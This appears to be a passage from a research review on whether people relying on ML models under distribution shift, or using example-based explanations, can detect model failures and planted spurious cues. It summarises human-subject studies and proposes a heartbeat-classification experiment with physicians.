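| Task | Shifted cases | AI accuracy, familiar and shifted | Unaided people, familiar and shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | Defendants under 25 | 68.4%, 55.0% | 60.9%, 55.9% |
| COMPAS | Defendants under 26 | 65.5%, 56.1% | 60.0%, 54.5% |
| Biographies | Under 281 characters | 84.1%, 76.6% | 63.5%, 68.4% |

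For each task, 1,296 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged ten familiar and ten shifted cases. The explanations highlighted the features that counted for or against an answer, and some people could also edit the case to see whether the answer changed. The only exemplars in the experiment were five or six representative cases with highlights, which most participants studied first. A program had chosen them to cover the important features, not because they resembled the cases people would judge later.

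On the two defendant tasks, people agreed with the AI about ten percentage points less often on shifted cases than on familiar ones. With ICPSR, they also accepted fewer of its wrong answers on the shifted cases. But people who never saw the AI's answers also matched its errors less often on those cases, so the drop can't be due entirely to people sensing that the model was less reliable with young defendants.

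With the biographies, people agreed with the AI slightly more on the shifted cases, and in most conditions the number of its errors they accepted did not clearly change. Liu and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI because short biographies left them unsure. On shifted cases in both ICPSR and the biographies, people who saw the AI's answers and highlights generally accepted more errors than people who worked without help.

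Letting people edit the cases did not reduce false acceptance, although on the defendant tasks it made them more likely to find the AI's help useful. Studying the representative cases did not clearly help with defendants either, since people who studied them and then worked alone were no more accurate than people who had seen only two practice cases. However, participants were judging defendants, not predicting the model's answers, so those who studied the cases may have learned something about the model that the experiment did not measure.

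Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, studied covariate shift, where only the inputs change. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), their participants relied on the model more on out-of-distribution data, where it performed worse. This is in the same direction as Liu and colleagues' result for biographies but not their results for defendants. A plausible explanation is that unfamiliar inputs increase reliance when they make people doubt themselves more than they doubt the model. Chiang and Yin's result concerns reliance in general and is not evidence about the effect of showing exemplars.

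### Forecasts on shifted inputs

None of these studies showed people exemplars and then asked them to forecast failures on shifted inputs. The closest test remains Vamshi and Yang's racing-car experiment, but its participants only had to recognise that a road was strange.

*Conditional Delegation* examines a related task, content moderation, in which people decide in advance which regions of the input a model can handle alone, a form of failure forecasting. The paper's hypothesis was that these regions would be harder to identify for out-of-distribution inputs, because the model was more likely to rely on spurious patterns there. If so, an overseer who chose regions from familiar examples could delegate the wrong cases.

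Researchers could test professionals directly with the heartbeat data, which include a fifth class, "unknown", that Suresh and colleagues left out. Physicians would first study familiar beats with their neighbours. They would then see a mixture of familiar and "unknown" beats, without the model's answers, and predict which ones it would misclassify. The mixture would also need distorted recordings of familiar beats that the model still classifies correctly, to test whether physicians can tell failures from beats that only look strange. A comparison group would study the beats and labels without the neighbours, to show whether the neighbours improved predictions.

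### Cues that nobody suspects

A model can also fail on a familiar-looking input because it relies on a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it, such as the sand behind the camel. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted such cues to see whether explanations would reveal them. For example, they added a hospital's tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as relying on a cue if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of the model's answers to the class paired with that cue, and as normal if no cue switched more than 10%.

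Their example-based method ranked training images by influence functions, not by nearness. For a tagged X-ray, more tagged training images ranked near the top for the model that relied on the tag than for a normal model. For untagged X-rays, the researchers compared how many top-ranked images came from the correct class, and their test could not distinguish the two models. An overseer would therefore have to examine an input containing the cue and know which feature to look for.

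Even then, the examples might be reassuring. If every tagged training image shows a young child, the examples retrieved for a tagged X-ray of another young child will also show young children, all correctly labelled. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this can create illusory confidence in the defective model. A tagged X-ray of an adult would be revealing, but if such cases made up 1% of X-rays, someone who inspected 50 random X-rays would have about a 60% chance of seeing none.

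The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They told some participants about possible spurious cues and left the others to discover them. The median recommendations, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), were:

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Model using a cue, not told | Model using a cue, told |
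|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Training images made people who had not been warned more cautious about the defective model, but just as cautious about the normal one. The median rating was 3 in every condition, so there is no sign that the images helped anyone tell the models apart. Only people who knew about the cue and saw concept scores, which measure how much an answer depends on a named feature, rejected the defective model. Medians on a five-point scale can hide smaller differences. Nearest neighbours might also have worked better than influential images, because a network that relies on a tag could place tagged images close together, so a tagged adult's hand might retrieve images of children's hands.

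*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It presents a way to score different kinds of explanation on how well they detect unknown cues, and according to its subtitle, some may be effective. But even when explanations differ between a sound model and a defective one, a person may not notice the difference or understand its cause. Adebayo and colleagues found the methods they tested especially weak for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background.

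An editing tool could make the search easier, because an overseer could add a tag to any X-ray instead of waiting for the rare case that exposes the problem. But the overseer would still have to think of trying this. In the heartbeat study, participants seldom used the editor when the neighbours looked alike and had the same label, as the neighbours of a tagged child's X-ray might.
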